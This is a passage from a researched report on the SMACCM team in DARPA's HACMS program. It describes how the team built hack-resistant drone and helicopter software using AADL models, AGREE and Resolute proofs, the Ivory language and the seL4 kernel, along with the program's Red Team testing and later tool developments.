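# The SMACCM team in DARPA's HACMS program: building attack-resistant aircraft software from a verified architecture

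## The team, its task and who did what

SMACCM (Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models) was a research project that ran from August 2012 to April 2017 and rebuilt the software of two unmanned aircraft to withstand hacking. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded it under its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. The avionics company Rockwell Collins led the team, which also included the University of Minnesota, the software research firm Galois, the aircraft maker Boeing and the Australian research institute NICTA. They modelled the layout of an aircraft's software, proved security properties of the model, then generated the flying system from it. They tried the method first on a hobbyist's quadcopter and then on the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

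### Why DARPA looked beyond patching

The usual defence against hacking is to patch each flaw after someone finds it. At DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) Proposers’ Day* (2012), a briefing for would-be contractors, program manager Kathleen Fisher argued that defenders could not win this way. Virus scanners and patches deal with known flaws and can miss new ones, and she said a third of all vulnerabilities were in the security software itself. Vehicles are even harder to protect because their processors are small, their software must meet strict timing deadlines, and a patch to a control system may need lengthy re-testing or even a recall.

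In 2011 Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed four ways to replace all the software in a car without touching it. One used a doctored song that ran an attacker's code when the car's CD player read it. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), an overview by the program's three managers, describes this work and the 2015 attack on a moving Jeep that led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

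DARPA wanted to keep such flaws out during development. According to its program page, *HACMS*, the agency sought technology for building "high-assurance" vehicles and similar machines, meaning that their software does what its specification requires and also has stated safety and security properties. The program used formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying software and proving properties of it, usually with a computer checking the proof. Unlike a test, which samples a program's behaviour, a proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. Fisher and colleagues stress this dependence on assumptions. A proof does not help if an assumption fails on the real machine or if the proved property is weaker than the one the user needed.

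The idea was decades old, but for most of that time it had not worked on software large enough to be useful. seL4, a small operating-system kernel from NICTA, and CompCert, a C compiler from the French institute INRIA, helped persuade DARPA that it now might. Both already had machine-checked proofs of correctness. The underlying tools had also become much faster. On one set of logic problems, the best solver of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds to solve 80, while the best solver of 2011 needed 40 seconds on the same hardware. Even so, Fisher told Seffers and Ackerman, in *Software Increases Unmanned Craft Survivability*, that the program had "given up trying to verify legacy code". Its researchers would write new code and verify that instead.

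### The air team, the ground team and the money

DARPA divided HACMS into five technical areas: military vehicle experts, operating systems, control systems, integration, and a Red Team to attack the results. It ran two groups in parallel, one for aircraft and one for ground vehicles. DARPA assembled the ground group from separate bidders, including SRI, Carnegie Mellon University, and HRL (Hughes Research Laboratory) with General Motors. That group's first vehicles were a small robot called the LandShark and an American car. SMACCM, the air group, had a simpler structure, with Rockwell Collins as prime contractor and the other four members as subcontractors.

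The air project cost 18 million US dollars over four and a half years, according to *SMACCM*, the project page of Trustworthy Systems, the NICTA group that took part. At least one partner received DARPA's money through the prime contractor, Rockwell Collins. The University of Minnesota's project entry, *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models*, lists the Department of Defense and Rockwell Collins as funders and gives the dates as 1 August 2012 to 28 April 2017.

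Some accounts list HRL as a sixth member of the team. McKenna (2017) does so in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, as did Rockwell Collins in an April 2017 announcement, which survives in Satellite Evolution's *DARPA selects Rockwell Collins to apply cybersecurity technology to new platforms* (2017). The other evidence suggests that HRL was not a member. When the contract was new, Rees (2012) and Nextgov's *Aviation electronics firm nabs DARPA unmanned security contract* (2012) listed only the other five members. The team's 314-page final report, *Secure mathematically-assured composition of control models* (Cofer, Backes and colleagues, 2017), has 14 authors, none from HRL. Trustworthy Systems identifies HRL as the leader of the Ground Transition Team, the later form of the ground-vehicle effort. NICTA's group, Galois and Minnesota also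 worked on that team, so Rockwell Collins's announcement probably combined the two teams' lists of partners. McKenna also dates the selection of Rockwell Collins to 2013, a year too late.

### The five members

Rockwell Collins, based in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, had worked on formal methods for more than a decade before it won the contract. Darren Cofer, a fellow at its Advanced Technology Center, was the project's usual spokesman and the first author of its main papers. Andrew Gacek and John Backes worked with him. The company had to integrate the whole team's work. It also joined the University of Minnesota, where Michael Whalen was the principal researcher, in building the tools for analysing an aircraft's architecture. Both organisations worked from models in AADL, a standard notation for a system's hardware, its software components and the connections between them.

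Minnesota worked on compositional reasoning, which means deriving a property of the whole aircraft from properties of its parts without revisiting the proof of each part. Fisher thought the program depended on it, and told Seffers and Ackerman that "compositionality is the only way to build large systems."

Galois, of Portland, Oregon, wrote flight-control code. Its authors on the team's papers are Lee Pike, Adam Foltzer and Michal Podhradsky. The firm created a language, Ivory, whose compiler generates C without memory errors, and rewrote the quadcopter's control and communication software in it instead of writing C by hand. A companion language, Tower, describes how the separate tasks on the aircraft connect. From a Tower program, the compiler produces the C code that joins the tasks and an AADL model of their connections for Rockwell Collins and Minnesota to analyse.

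A NICTA group that included Gerwin Klein, June Andronick, Ihor Kuz and Gernot Heiser supplied the operating systems, seL4 and the much smaller eChronos, which was for processors too limited to run seL4. Above all, the rest of the team needed this layer to ensure that components kept apart in the architecture model stayed apart on the actual chip, whatever any of them tried to do.

Boeing provided the real aircraft, a helicopter. Fisher explains in *DARPA’s HACMS Program* that only Boeing's engineers had access to it, while the quadcopter was open to every researcher. Researchers therefore developed and demonstrated each technique on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied it to the helicopter. Douglas Stuart of Boeing Research and Technology is the company's author on the team's main paper, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues,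 but engineers from Boeing's defence business also took part. Cofer and colleagues count this as evidence that ordinary developers of military systems can use the tools. It is fair evidence, though somewhat weakened by their remark that the researchers gave "some support".

During the project, NICTA became Data61, part of the Australian science agency CSIRO. Its seL4 group is called Trustworthy Systems. Rockwell Collins is now Collins Aerospace, and *Briefcase Full of Proofs* (Cofer, 2021) uses the new name in presenting a successor project for DARPA, again with Data61 as a partner.

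### Two computers on each aircraft

Both aircraft carry two computers. The mission computer communicates with the ground station, encrypts and decrypts the traffic, and hosts payloads such as a video camera. The flight computer keeps the aircraft stable and has to meet strict deadlines many times a second. The quadcopter originally had a single processor. In the second of the program's three 18-month phases, the team added another so that the quadcopter would resemble the helicopter, and connected the two processors by a CAN bus (a simple network common in cars).

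The mission computer receives everything sent to the aircraft by radio from the ground station, so most of the security effort went there. The flight computer sits behind it. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system with no formal proof, because its hardware required a commercial system. Cofer and colleagues accepted this gap on the ground that the mission computer isolates the flight computer from the outside world.

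The mission computer also had to run unverified software. Designers can rarely replace everything on a real vehicle, so the team ran the quadcopter's camera program on ordinary Linux in its own partition, alongside the verified code. The verified code therefore had to keep working even though an attacker might already control that partition.

### The Red Team

DARPA paid a separate group to attack the vehicles at the start of the program and again at the end of each phase. Draper Laboratory, a non-profit engineering company, led this Red Team, with Assured Information Security (AIS) and Oxford University as subcontractors. According to Draper's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the Red Team's final report, AIS did most of the penetration testing (simulated attacks on the running systems), while Draper and Oxford built their own formal tools to look for faults in the code.

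The testers knew more than most real attackers would. They had the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and binaries, and they attended design meetings. Fisher and colleagues report that the testers had six weeks with the vehicles at the start and six weeks at the end of each of the first two phases, though Fisher had earlier told Seffers and Ackerman that the opening round took a month per vehicle. In the second phase the testers also received administrator rights inside the Linux partition, so that they could start as if they had already broken in and see how much further they could get.

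Some of the terms limited the Red Team. In the first phase they could not tamper with the hardware or touch the aircraft, and Draper Laboratory notes an early decision to leave many aspects of communications security outside the program. Cofer and colleagues call the team's members "friendly adversaries", who reported what they found so that the builders could fix it in the next version.

### What an attacker may do

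HACMS as a whole assumed an attacker who knows everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but has no physical access to it. The program prioritized remote attacks because one person could use them to strike many vehicles at once across a wide area. It also assumed that the hardware was correct. Cofer and colleagues added two assumptions for aircraft.

The first concerns the authority of legitimate users, who may order the aircraft to do anything, including crash. A military operator might have good reason to destroy a drone, so the team did not try to separate wise commands from foolish ones. The software only has to check that a command is well formed and comes from someone entitled to send it. An attacker who steals an authorised user's identity can therefore give any command that user could, and Cofer and colleagues concede that they have no straightforward remedy.

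The other assumption is that nobody can prevent jamming. An attacker can always block the radio link with noise, or flood the receiver with messages that it must spend time rejecting. So the team could not promise that every legitimate command would arrive. But it could require the aircraft to refuse unauthorised commands, to carry out authorised ones promptly while the link works, and to respond sensibly when it detects an attack on the link.

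All of this depends on the encryption, which the aircraft uses to distinguish genuine messages from forged ones. Cofer and colleagues name its adequacy as a main concern. Proofs about how the software handles decrypted messages hold only if the encryption is sound, but much of communications security was out of scope, and HACMS examined the encryption's soundness less closely than the code.

To turn these assumptions into requirements, the team started with known attacks from a public catalogue, the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification. It drew general principles from these attacks, such as user authorisation and secure storage, and derived requirements for the aircraft from those principles. It also went through a companion list of common software weaknesses and set out to eliminate the ones that many attacks exploit. Two of the resulting requirements are that the aircraft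 executes only well-formed commands from the ground station, and that it carries out its no-communication behaviour, a response fixed in advance, if the link to the ground fails.

### Four claims to establish

A proof about a design does not by itself protect an aircraft, because the code may still be wrong or the operating system may let one program overwrite another. Cofer and colleagues therefore set out to establish four claims, all of which have to hold. They do not assign the claims to team members, but most of the matches are clear from the division of labour.

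The architecture model describes each subsystem, its interfaces and the data it shares. The team had to show that the model is correct, meaning that a system arranged this way has the security properties it needs. Rockwell Collins and Minnesota were responsible for this, and their tools AGREE and Resolute work directly on the AADL model.

Each software component must be correct, meaning that it satisfies its contract and contains no flaw that an attacker could exploit. The contract states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Galois was responsible for the correctness of the quadcopter's components. On the helicopter, Boeing's engineers rewrote critical components in Galois's language.

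Tasks must run at the times and on the processors that the model specifies, and data must travel only along the model's connections. If the model has no connection between the camera software and the flight commands, nothing may pass between them. NICTA, later Data61, was responsible for ensuring this, except on the helicopter's flight computer, where the team relied on isolation instead of a verified operating system.

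To support the claim that the built system matches the model, the team used a tool called Trusted Build to generate the connecting code and configuration from the AADL model, so that no engineer would have to copy the design by hand and perhaps make a mistake. Several members shared responsibility for this claim. Rockwell Collins and Minnesota handled integration, but the tool had to combine their model with Galois's components and Data61's operating systems, and Boeing had to make the result run on a helicopter.

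## Checking the architecture first: AADL, AGREE and Resolute

The engineering body SAE International publishes AADL, the Architecture Analysis and Design Language, as standard AS5506. AGREE uses the team's AADL models to prove properties of how the system behaves over time. Resolute combines the model's layout with other evidence to build an argument that the system is secure.

### What an AADL model contains

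An AADL model describes hardware (processors, buses, memories and input/output devices) and software (processes, the threads that run inside them, and subprograms). A process in AADL is a logical memory space, and a thread is a task that a processor runs on a schedule. The model also records the components' interfaces and connections, and which software runs on which hardware.

The model treats each component as a black box and only refers to its source files. *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) reports that the quadcopter's flight software has more than 7,000 lines of AADL, with 35 threads, and more than 50,000 lines of C.

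Leaving out the code makes the analysis feasible. A model checker is a program that tries to prove that a property holds in every state a system can reach, and the number of states can multiply with each added component. *Compositional Verification of Architectural Models* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2012) describes two earlier approaches to this problem. Some researchers put every component's implementation into one large model, which was accurate but did not scale. Others replaced each component with a simplified state machine, which scaled better but could stop matching the real component. Cofer and colleagues instead represented each component by its contract. Certification rules already require detailed requirements for aircraft software, so engineers start with much of the material for a contract.

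### Proving contracts with AGREE

AGREE, the Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment, predates HACMS. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota developed it in a 12-month project under META, an earlier DARPA program on designing complex machines. The first version stored contracts as plain text strings attached to AADL components. Its developers considered this expedient but shallow, and soon used AADL's "annex" mechanism, which lets toolmakers add syntax to the language, to give contracts their own sublanguage.

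Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2013), in *AGREE Users Guide*, teach the tool with a system of three components:

| Component | Receives | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the system's input | input < 20 | output < 2 × input |
| B | A's output | input < 20 | output < input + 15 |
| C | the outputs of A and B | nothing | output = sum of its two inputs |
| Whole system | input from outside | input < 10 | output < 50 |

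*Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (Cofer, Backes and colleagues, 2016) lists four things AGREE must prove about this system. The system's assumption must imply A's assumption. The system's assumption and A's guarantee must together imply B's assumption. C's assumption must follow in the same way, which is trivial because C assumes nothing. The system's assumption and all three components' guarantees must together imply the system's guarantee.

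If all the values are integers, the proof succeeds. The system's input is at most 9, so A's output is below 18, or at most 17. That satisfies B's assumption, so B's output is below 32, or at most 31. C adds the two outputs and gets at most 17 + 31 = 48.

With real numbers the same design fails. The input can be arbitrarily close to 10, so A's output can approach 20, B's can approach 35, and their sum can approach 55. AGREE reports a counterexample with an input of 9.5 and an output of 50. A could produce 18 and B 32, for example, both within their contracts. The guide suggests limiting the input to values below 8, which is safe but stricter than necessary. The output is always below four times the input plus 15, so any input up to 8.75 keeps the output below 50.

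The result also depends on how the components are connected. If B took the system's input instead of A's output, the sum would stay below 45 and the proof would succeed for real numbers too. This analysis requires no knowledge of how A, B or C works inside.

### Avoiding circular reasoning

For a system of *n* components, AGREE generates *n* + 1 proof obligations, one for each component's assumptions and one for the system's guarantee. When components depend on each other, the reasoning can become circular. Suppose two components each guarantee to output zero as long as they have received only zeros from the other. Deriving each guarantee from the other doesn't prove that the outputs are zero, because both components could output one from the start without breaking either contract.

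AGREE breaks such circles by reasoning over time. The 2012 paper uses three operators from temporal logic. `G(f)` means that f holds at every instant, `H(f)` that f has held at every instant up to now, and `Z(f)` that f held at the previous instant or that there was no previous instant. A component with assumption A and guarantee P has the contract `G(H(A) → P)`, so it must keep its guarantee as long as its assumption has always held.

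Write `A_S` and `P_S` for the system's assumption and guarantee, `A_c` for the assumption of component c, and `C` for the assumptions and guarantees of all the components together. The obligations are:

- for each component c, `G((H(A_S) ∧ Z(H(C)) ∧ Θ_c) → A_c)`
- for the system, `G((H(A_S) ∧ H(C)) → P_S)`

`Θ_c` stands for the contracts that `c` may rely on at the current instant. AGREE chooses them by ordering the components. Each component may rely on the current contracts of those before it, but for all the others it may assume only that their contracts held through the previous instant. In the example with the zeros, at least one component therefore has to justify its assumption without using the other's current output, so the false proof fails.

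Cofer and colleagues show by induction over time that these obligations are enough to prove `G(H(A_S) → P_S)`. The induction step assumes that every contract has held up to the previous instant, then goes through the components in order. Each component's obligation implies that its assumption holds now, and its contract then implies its guarantee. After the last component, the system's obligation implies the system's guarantee. At the first instant there is no history, so the obligations have to hold without it.

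Their test case was an airliner's flight control system with two redundant guidance units that send data to each other. One requirement was that the system never command a sharp pitch change, even if a component fails. Neither unit needed the other's guarantee at the same instant, so AGREE found an order automatically, and the proof for that layer took about five seconds. When components do depend on each other at the same instant, the user has to choose the order.

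### The model checker and its limits

AGREE translates the model and contracts into Lustre, a language for systems that compute in steps, and passes the result to a model checker, which carries out the proofs. The META version of AGREE used Kind. For HACMS, the team used JKind, Rockwell Collins's Java version of Kind.

JKind works by k-induction. It checks that a property holds for the first *k* steps, and then that if the property holds for any *k* consecutive steps, it also holds at the next one. If both checks succeed, the property holds at every step. Some true properties are too weak to pass the second check, and the user then has to add a lemma, an extra property that AGREE must also prove.

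Splitting up the proof can save a lot of time. In 2016, Cofer and colleagues analyzed a medical infusion pump both as a single model and component by component. Checking the single model took more than an hour and proved only 12 of 19 properties, while the analysis by components took 4 minutes 33 seconds. Translating the English requirements into AGREE's notation also exposed errors before any proof ran. In some cases, a component's requirements contradicted each other, so nobody could have built it.

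A successful proof still depends on several simplifications. The 2013 guide warns that AGREE treats fixed-size machine integers as unlimited and floating-point numbers as exact fractions, so it can miss an overflow or a rounding error. AGREE also accepts any statement the user marks with "assert" without checking it, a practice the guide calls "extremely dangerous". It assumed, too, that all components run in step. According to the 2012 paper, a clean result does not ensure correctness for systems whose components run out of step, and in 2016 the developers still planned to add richer timing.

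AGREE proves each layer from the contracts of the layer directly below. The largest gap is at the bottom of the model, where AGREE assumes the contracts of components that the model does not divide further. Someone has to establish those contracts by other means, such as model checking or testing the component itself.

### Who may command the helicopter

The team's main published use of AGREE in HACMS was on the helicopter's radio protocol, STANAG 4586. This NATO standard lets any compliant ground station control any compliant drone, so several stations may be in contact with one aircraft, and they should not all have the same authority. Defense Update's *STANAG 4586* lists five levels of interoperability. At level 1 a station receives data from the aircraft's payload indirectly, at level 2 it receives surveillance data directly, and from level 3 upward it has some form of control.

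A station sends messages to request a level, which it needs for other messages, such as those that set new waypoints or steer the camera. Cofer and colleagues used AGREE to verify that the helicopter does not act on a message from a station whose level is too low, and that it grants a level only when the aircraft's current state and the permissions set at the start of the mission allow it.

This problem suits AGREE because the right answer depends on a history of requests and grants that testers could not cover exhaustively. AGREE verified the design, although Cofer and colleagues describe the result as verifying that the helicopter implements the protocol correctly. The components that track levels and check messages were at the bottom of the model, so their code needed separate evidence. The result also does not cover a station that has stolen another's identity.

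### Building an argument with Resolute

Contracts about inputs and outputs cannot express some of the reasons for trusting an aircraft, such as the strength of its encryption, the proofs about its operating system and the results of tests. Engineers often collect such reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has a stated property. They divide a main claim into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. Because they usually write the case by hand, a change to the design can invalidate part of it without anyone noticing. Resolute generates the case from the AADL model, so engineers can regenerate it whenever the model changes.

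The user supplies claims and rules. A claim is a statement with a blank in it, such as "other processes cannot alter the memory of process *p*", where *p* is the blank. A rule gives conditions that are enough to establish a claim. These can include other claims, as well as computations that look up or calculate something from the model, such as which memory a process uses or how long its messages take. Computations can also call outside tools, such as a scheduling analyser.

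Resolute treats a failed claim and a false computation differently. A computation gives a complete answer, so a rule may depend on the result being false. Failing to prove a claim means only that the available rules and evidence were not enough. Gacek and colleagues therefore do not allow an argument to use the negation of a claim. To argue that a process's memory has been violated, a user has to write a separate claim with its own rules.

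To start an analysis, the user adds a "prove" statement that applies a claim to a particular component. Resolute searches for a rule that concludes that claim, then tries to prove the rule's conditions in the same way, much like the programming language Prolog. If a rule covers every thread or connection, Resolute can check them one by one because a model has a finite number of them. The finished proof is the assurance case, with the names of the model's components filled in.

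### Tracing commands back to Decrypt

The team wanted to show that the motors respond only to genuine commands from the ground station. This depends on both the encryption algorithm and the architecture. Even perfect encryption would not protect the motors if a message could reach them without passing through Decrypt, the component that decrypts and checks messages.

Resolute checks this with two rules. The first is that a component receives only messages that have passed Decrypt if every connection into it carries either sensor data or messages that have passed Decrypt. The second is that a connection carries only messages that have passed Decrypt if nobody can alter its contents and its source is either Decrypt or a component that satisfies the first rule. Each rule refers to the other, so Resolute follows the connections backwards through the aircraft's architecture.

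In a simple, sound model, the motor controller has two inputs, one from a sensor and one from a navigation component. The sensor connection passes immediately. For the other, Resolute checks that the connection is unalterable and then traces back to the navigation component. That component's only input comes from Decrypt over another unalterable connection, so the search ends and Resolute marks every claim with a tick.

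Gacek and colleagues then ran the same claims and rules on a model with a safety controller that could send messages to the aircraft without going through Decrypt. This time Resolute could not prove the claim about one connection, so it marked that claim and those that depended on it as failed. The user could click on a failed claim to find the responsible part of the model. An engineer might add a safety controller with good intentions, and a reviewer reading a handwritten security argument could easily miss its effect.

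They built this example on a simplified aircraft. The full model had seven times as many software components, but all the rules carried over unchanged except the two that traced messages. Those two had to be replaced because data in the full model flowed in loops, and if two components send data to each other, following their inputs backwards never ends. The new rules worked forwards. They calculated the set of all components that a message could reach before passing through Decrypt, included an argument that this set was complete, and checked that it gave no access to the motor controller.

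### Bringing in the kernel's proof

Resolute relies on work from elsewhere in the team to support the claim about protected memory. One rule accepts the claim if the model names seL4 as the process's operating system, because NICTA's group had proved that seL4 keeps processes apart. Resolute checks only the name in the model and does not re-examine the proof. The name is meaningful only because Trusted Build generated the real system from the same model.

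For processes on other operating systems, an alternative rule requires every process that shares the same physical memory to be memory-safe, meaning that it never reads or writes outside its own data. Each process needs its own subclaim, and the overall claim fails if even one process is unverified. With seL4, the engineers could avoid having to establish memory safety for every other process sharing the memory.

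Resolute guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the user's rules. Gacek and colleagues say it cannot check whether those rules are sound, and they leave that to expert review. Their own printed rules show why review is needed. A component with no incoming connections passes the component rule automatically, because it has no connection that could fail the test. An onboard program that generated its own commands could therefore send them to the motors over an unalterable connection and still pass, although none of its messages had been through Decrypt. A reviewer would have to notice this and either change the rule or show that the aircraft had no such program.

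### How the tools have changed

Both tools remained in use after HACMS. *AGREE tool demonstration* (Backes, 2016) counts 16 publications on uses of AGREE by October 2016. DARPA's follow-up program, CASE, then addressed some of the gaps. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer, 2022) describes a set of tools that can insert a protective component, such as a message filter, into an existing design. The engineer specifies the filter's behaviour as an AGREE contract, and a tool called SPLAT generates the code together with a proof that it meets the contract, so the contracts for these components no longer have to be taken on trust. Resolute's assurance case is automatically updated to record each insertion and the reason for it.

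Resolint, an offshoot of Resolute that Collins Aerospace (2025) presents as a "linter" (a checker for style and common mistakes), uses Resolute rules to test whether a model follows an organisation's modelling guidelines. In 2014 Resolute had no dedicated way to record an argument's assumptions, but the tool's current code repository, Collins Aerospace's *Resolute*, lists them among the things that claims can represent.

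*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) extends AGREE contracts to people by modelling a pilot working with software that learns when to warn about unreliable sensors. The contracts cover how the software should behave and how the pilot is assumed to behave. For example, if the pilot accepts a warning, the software should become more likely to issue it again. An extension called AMASE repeats the analysis with faulty components. The proofs are only as realistic as their assumptions about the pilot, whose behaviour no one can verify.

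Other recent work tries to make the method easier to use. *Creating Better System Models* (Kahn, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the method's slow adoption to a lack of commercial tools, poor integration and cryptic results. The group, from Collins Aerospace and the software company MathWorks, rebuilt AGREE-style contracts in MathWorks's commercial modelling software, with a version of the three-component system as an example. Their tool shows a counterexample as a diagram of messages passing between components, whereas AGREE prints a table of values.

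Collins Aerospace has also tried language models. *Towards Trustworthy Integration of Generative AI in the MBSE Development Lifecycle* (Tahat, Amundson and colleagues, 2025) describes AGREE-Dog, an assistant that explains a counterexample in English and suggests a repair, which AGREE then checks. Tahat and colleagues planted faults in a model of a self-driving car and ran 13 scenarios. All ended with a model that AGREE accepted, and people supplied less than 0.1% of the input. However, a repair can satisfy AGREE by loosening a contract that the designers needed. The researchers report that some suggested repairs violated system requirements, and they added a comparison with the written requirements to catch them.

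By 2026 the company had begun to move away from both AADL and AGREE. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) uses SysML v2, a more widely used modelling language, and contracts in a notation called GUMBO. This work is part of PROVERS, another DARPA program. An AI coding agent writes the contracts from English requirements, and a verifier called Logika checks the program code against them, so the proof extends to the code, while AGREE's covered only the model.

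On their test case, an infant incubator, the agent produced more than 40 contracts, and the code passed every check after the agent repaired about 17 initial errors. Without the team's reusable instructions, an agent had failed to finish even one block of contracts in 33 minutes. The instructions may not explain all of the improvement, since the recorded demonstrations that used them also used a newer version of the underlying model. The incubator is also a much smaller system than an aircraft.

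AADL is still developing. The standard has reached revision AS5506D, and *Formalization of the AADL Run-Time Services with Time* (Larson and Ahmad, 2025) extends an earlier mathematical definition of how AADL models run to include time. Galois is helping to lead work on a library that brings AADL's concepts into SysML v2, so engineers can describe threads, processors and buses there without translating their models by hand.

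## The research quadcopter: joining code, kernel and model

The team's quadcopter, the SMACCMcopter, was a modified 3D Robotics IRIS+. It ran Galois's code on NICTA's operating systems, and the team checked this arrangement with its architecture tools.

### The aircraft and its untrusted passenger

The IRIS+ comes with a Pixhawk, a small flight-control board with sensors for acceleration and orientation. The team kept the Pixhawk as the flight computer and mounted a more powerful mission computer, with an ARM Cortex-A15 processor, on top of the body. According to Trustworthy Systems' list of milestones, the quadcopter was flying with the eChronos operating system by January 2014 and was demonstrated with the mission computer added in August 2015.

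The flight computer ran SMACCMPilot, Galois's flight-control software, on eChronos. On the mission computer, seL4 hosted separate components for the radio, the encryption and the CAN bus to the flight computer, as well as a virtual machine (a software imitation of a whole computer) that ran Linux. A camera program in the virtual machine looked for objects of a chosen colour, calculated boxes around them and sent video to the ground. The virtual machine also contained the camera's drivers and an insecure WiFi link.

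Klein, Andronick and colleagues in the kernel group describe the method in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. They list the properties that must hold even if an attacker controls the virtual machine. Only authenticated commands from the ground station should reach the flight computer, with no extra messages added. The encryption keys should stay secret, and the camera software should not affect the flight.

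The design relies on restricting the connections between components. Only the crypto component holds the keys, and only it can send messages to the CAN driver. Linux is connected only to the crypto component, through a link that carries messages but gives no access to memory. An attacker in Linux therefore can't reach the keys or the flight computer unless the crypto component has a bug. Security also depends on the CAN driver, which writes to the bus and must not create messages of its own.

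This argument holds only if attackers cannot hijack the trusted components through a coding error and the boundaries in the diagram also exist on the chip.

### Ivory, Tower and SMACCMPilot

Most embedded software is in C or C++. Both languages let a program write outside its own data, and both leave the result of many mistakes undefined. Galois designed Ivory to exclude the features behind these errors:

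| Ivory forbids | What can go wrong in C |
|---|---|
| Allocating memory on the heap during a run | The program runs out of memory, or uses memory it has already released |
| Arrays of variable length | The compiler cannot tell which positions are safe to use |
| Pointer arithmetic | A pointer moves past the end of its data |
| Null pointers | The program follows a pointer that leads nowhere |
| Union types | The program reads data of one type as if it were another |
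| Conversions that may lose information, unless the programmer supplies a default | A large number silently becomes a different, smaller one |
| Pointers to data of no stated type | The program loses track of what the data is |

Programmers of safety-critical C often follow similar rules by convention, for example at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Ivory's type system enforces them.

Other languages, including Rust, already offered much of this protection. Cofer and colleagues explain that Galois also wanted a full programming language for writing macros, which are programs that generate other programs. Ivory is a library inside the language Haskell. A developer writes Haskell code that assembles an Ivory program, and the compiler turns that program into C. The Haskell code runs before the flight, so only the C goes on the aircraft.

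The quadcopter used Kalman filters to combine noisy sensor readings into an estimate of how it was moving. Galois described the filters as operations on matrices, and Haskell expanded them into C that was nearly identical to loops unrolled by hand. In the code closest to the hardware, the programmers gave addresses and control flags different types so that nobody could confuse them.

Ivory can also call C code, but its guarantees do not cover that code. Galois used this feature in the early SMACCMPilot to borrow components from ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot, and described its own software at that stage as alpha quality. Cofer and colleagues report that by the last phase, the team's technologies made up all of the quadcopter's software. That must exclude the Linux partition, which the team had deliberately left untrusted.

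Galois designed Tower, the companion language that connects the tasks, to prevent deadlocks, where tasks wait for each other forever, and race conditions, where the result depends on unpredictable timing.

None of this proves that the autopilot flies correctly, because a memory-safe program can still steer the aircraft the wrong way. Klein and colleagues write that, without further verification, Ivory gives good assurance that code will not crash or corrupt memory, but not that it behaves correctly.

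### What the operating systems guarantee

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C. Its central proof is of functional correctness, meaning that the kernel's formal specification predicts everything the C code can do. The kernel group then proved security properties of the specification, which carry over to the code.

These properties concern capabilities. A capability is a reference to an object the kernel manages, such as a thread or a block of memory, together with the holder's rights over it. A program cannot use an object without the right capability. One proof shows that no component can gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it. Another proves integrity, which means that a component cannot change data unless the policy allows it. If component A may only send messages to B, A can alter nothing outside itself except B's message buffer and the state of B's thread.

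Confidentiality is the corresponding property for reading, and means that a component cannot get information about another without permission. The proof covers hidden storage inside the kernel as well as open communication, but it excludes timing channels, so one component might still get information about another by measuring how long its own operations take.

Which proofs apply also depends on the version of the kernel. Klein and colleagues report that the full set, down to the binary code, covered seL4 on ARMv7 processors, but they list only functional correctness for the variant that supports virtual machines. The quadcopter hosted Linux in a virtual machine, so it probably used this variant. If it did, the integrity and confidentiality proofs did not formally cover the quadcopter's kernel.

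Cofer and colleagues also call eChronos, the flight computer's operating system, "formally verified", but less was proved about it than about seL4. The milestone Trustworthy Systems lists for February 2014 is a proof of "code-level properties" by model checking. The group also says eChronos is for microcontrollers without memory protection, where the operating system cannot stop a faulty task from overwriting another task's memory. The flight computer therefore depended more heavily on Ivory.

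### One connection, from the model to the kernel

The connection that carries commands from the crypto component to the CAN driver shows how the parts fit together. A single arrow represents this connection in the AADL model, and the finished system has to reproduce it.

Trusted Build turned the model into communication code, task priorities and schedules, and configuration for seL4, eChronos, Linux or VxWorks, the commercial system on the helicopter. Most of Trusted Build had no proof, because Cofer and colleagues verified only the communication code that it used on seL4.

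For seL4, Trusted Build generated a description for CAmkES, the kernel group's component platform. CAmkES lets components call each other's functions, share memory or signal events. If the crypto component calls a function in the CAN driver, for example, code generated by CAmkES packs the arguments into a message, sends it through the kernel, unpacks it on the other side and calls the real function. CAmkES also generates a proof that this has the same effect as calling the function directly. Because each piece of generated code comes with its own proof, nobody has to trust the generator. The group had completed this process only for remote function calls, though it expected shared memory and events to be easier.

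The kernel manages threads, memory pages and message endpoints rather than components, and a system of this size has tens of thousands of such objects and capabilities. CAmkES lists them all in a language called capDL. A second generated proof groups the objects by component and checks that the capabilities between groups exactly match the connections in the CAmkES description. The proof would fail if a stray capability let Linux write to the CAN driver's memory.

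When the computer starts, a program called the initialiser has access to all available memory. It creates the objects in the capDL list and hands out the capabilities. The kernel group proved that the result matches the list, but they proved this for a precise model of the initialiser, not its code. Klein and colleagues point out that even this exceeds what the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation, would require. After the initialiser finishes, seL4's own proofs apply.

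The weakest link is at the top, between AADL and CAmkES. The later proofs compare the system with the CAmkES description, so they cannot detect a mistake that Trusted Build made in producing it. *Model-Driven Development for the seL4 Microkernel Using the HAMR Framework* (Belt, Robby and colleagues, 2022) describes one such mistake, in which the model showed a one-way connection but Trusted Build's version let some information flow back from the receiver to the sender.

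No one joined these results into a single theorem that only authenticated commands reach the flight computer. Klein and colleagues call the link to the system-level security analysis "informal", though they thought an end-to-end theorem was feasible. The published proofs cover important parts of the system, but the argument that joins them still relies on people's judgement. They do not support the broader claim Cofer made at a 2017 briefing, where McKenna quotes him as saying that the team had "proofs of correctness" that its systems had no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit.

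### The same attack on two versions

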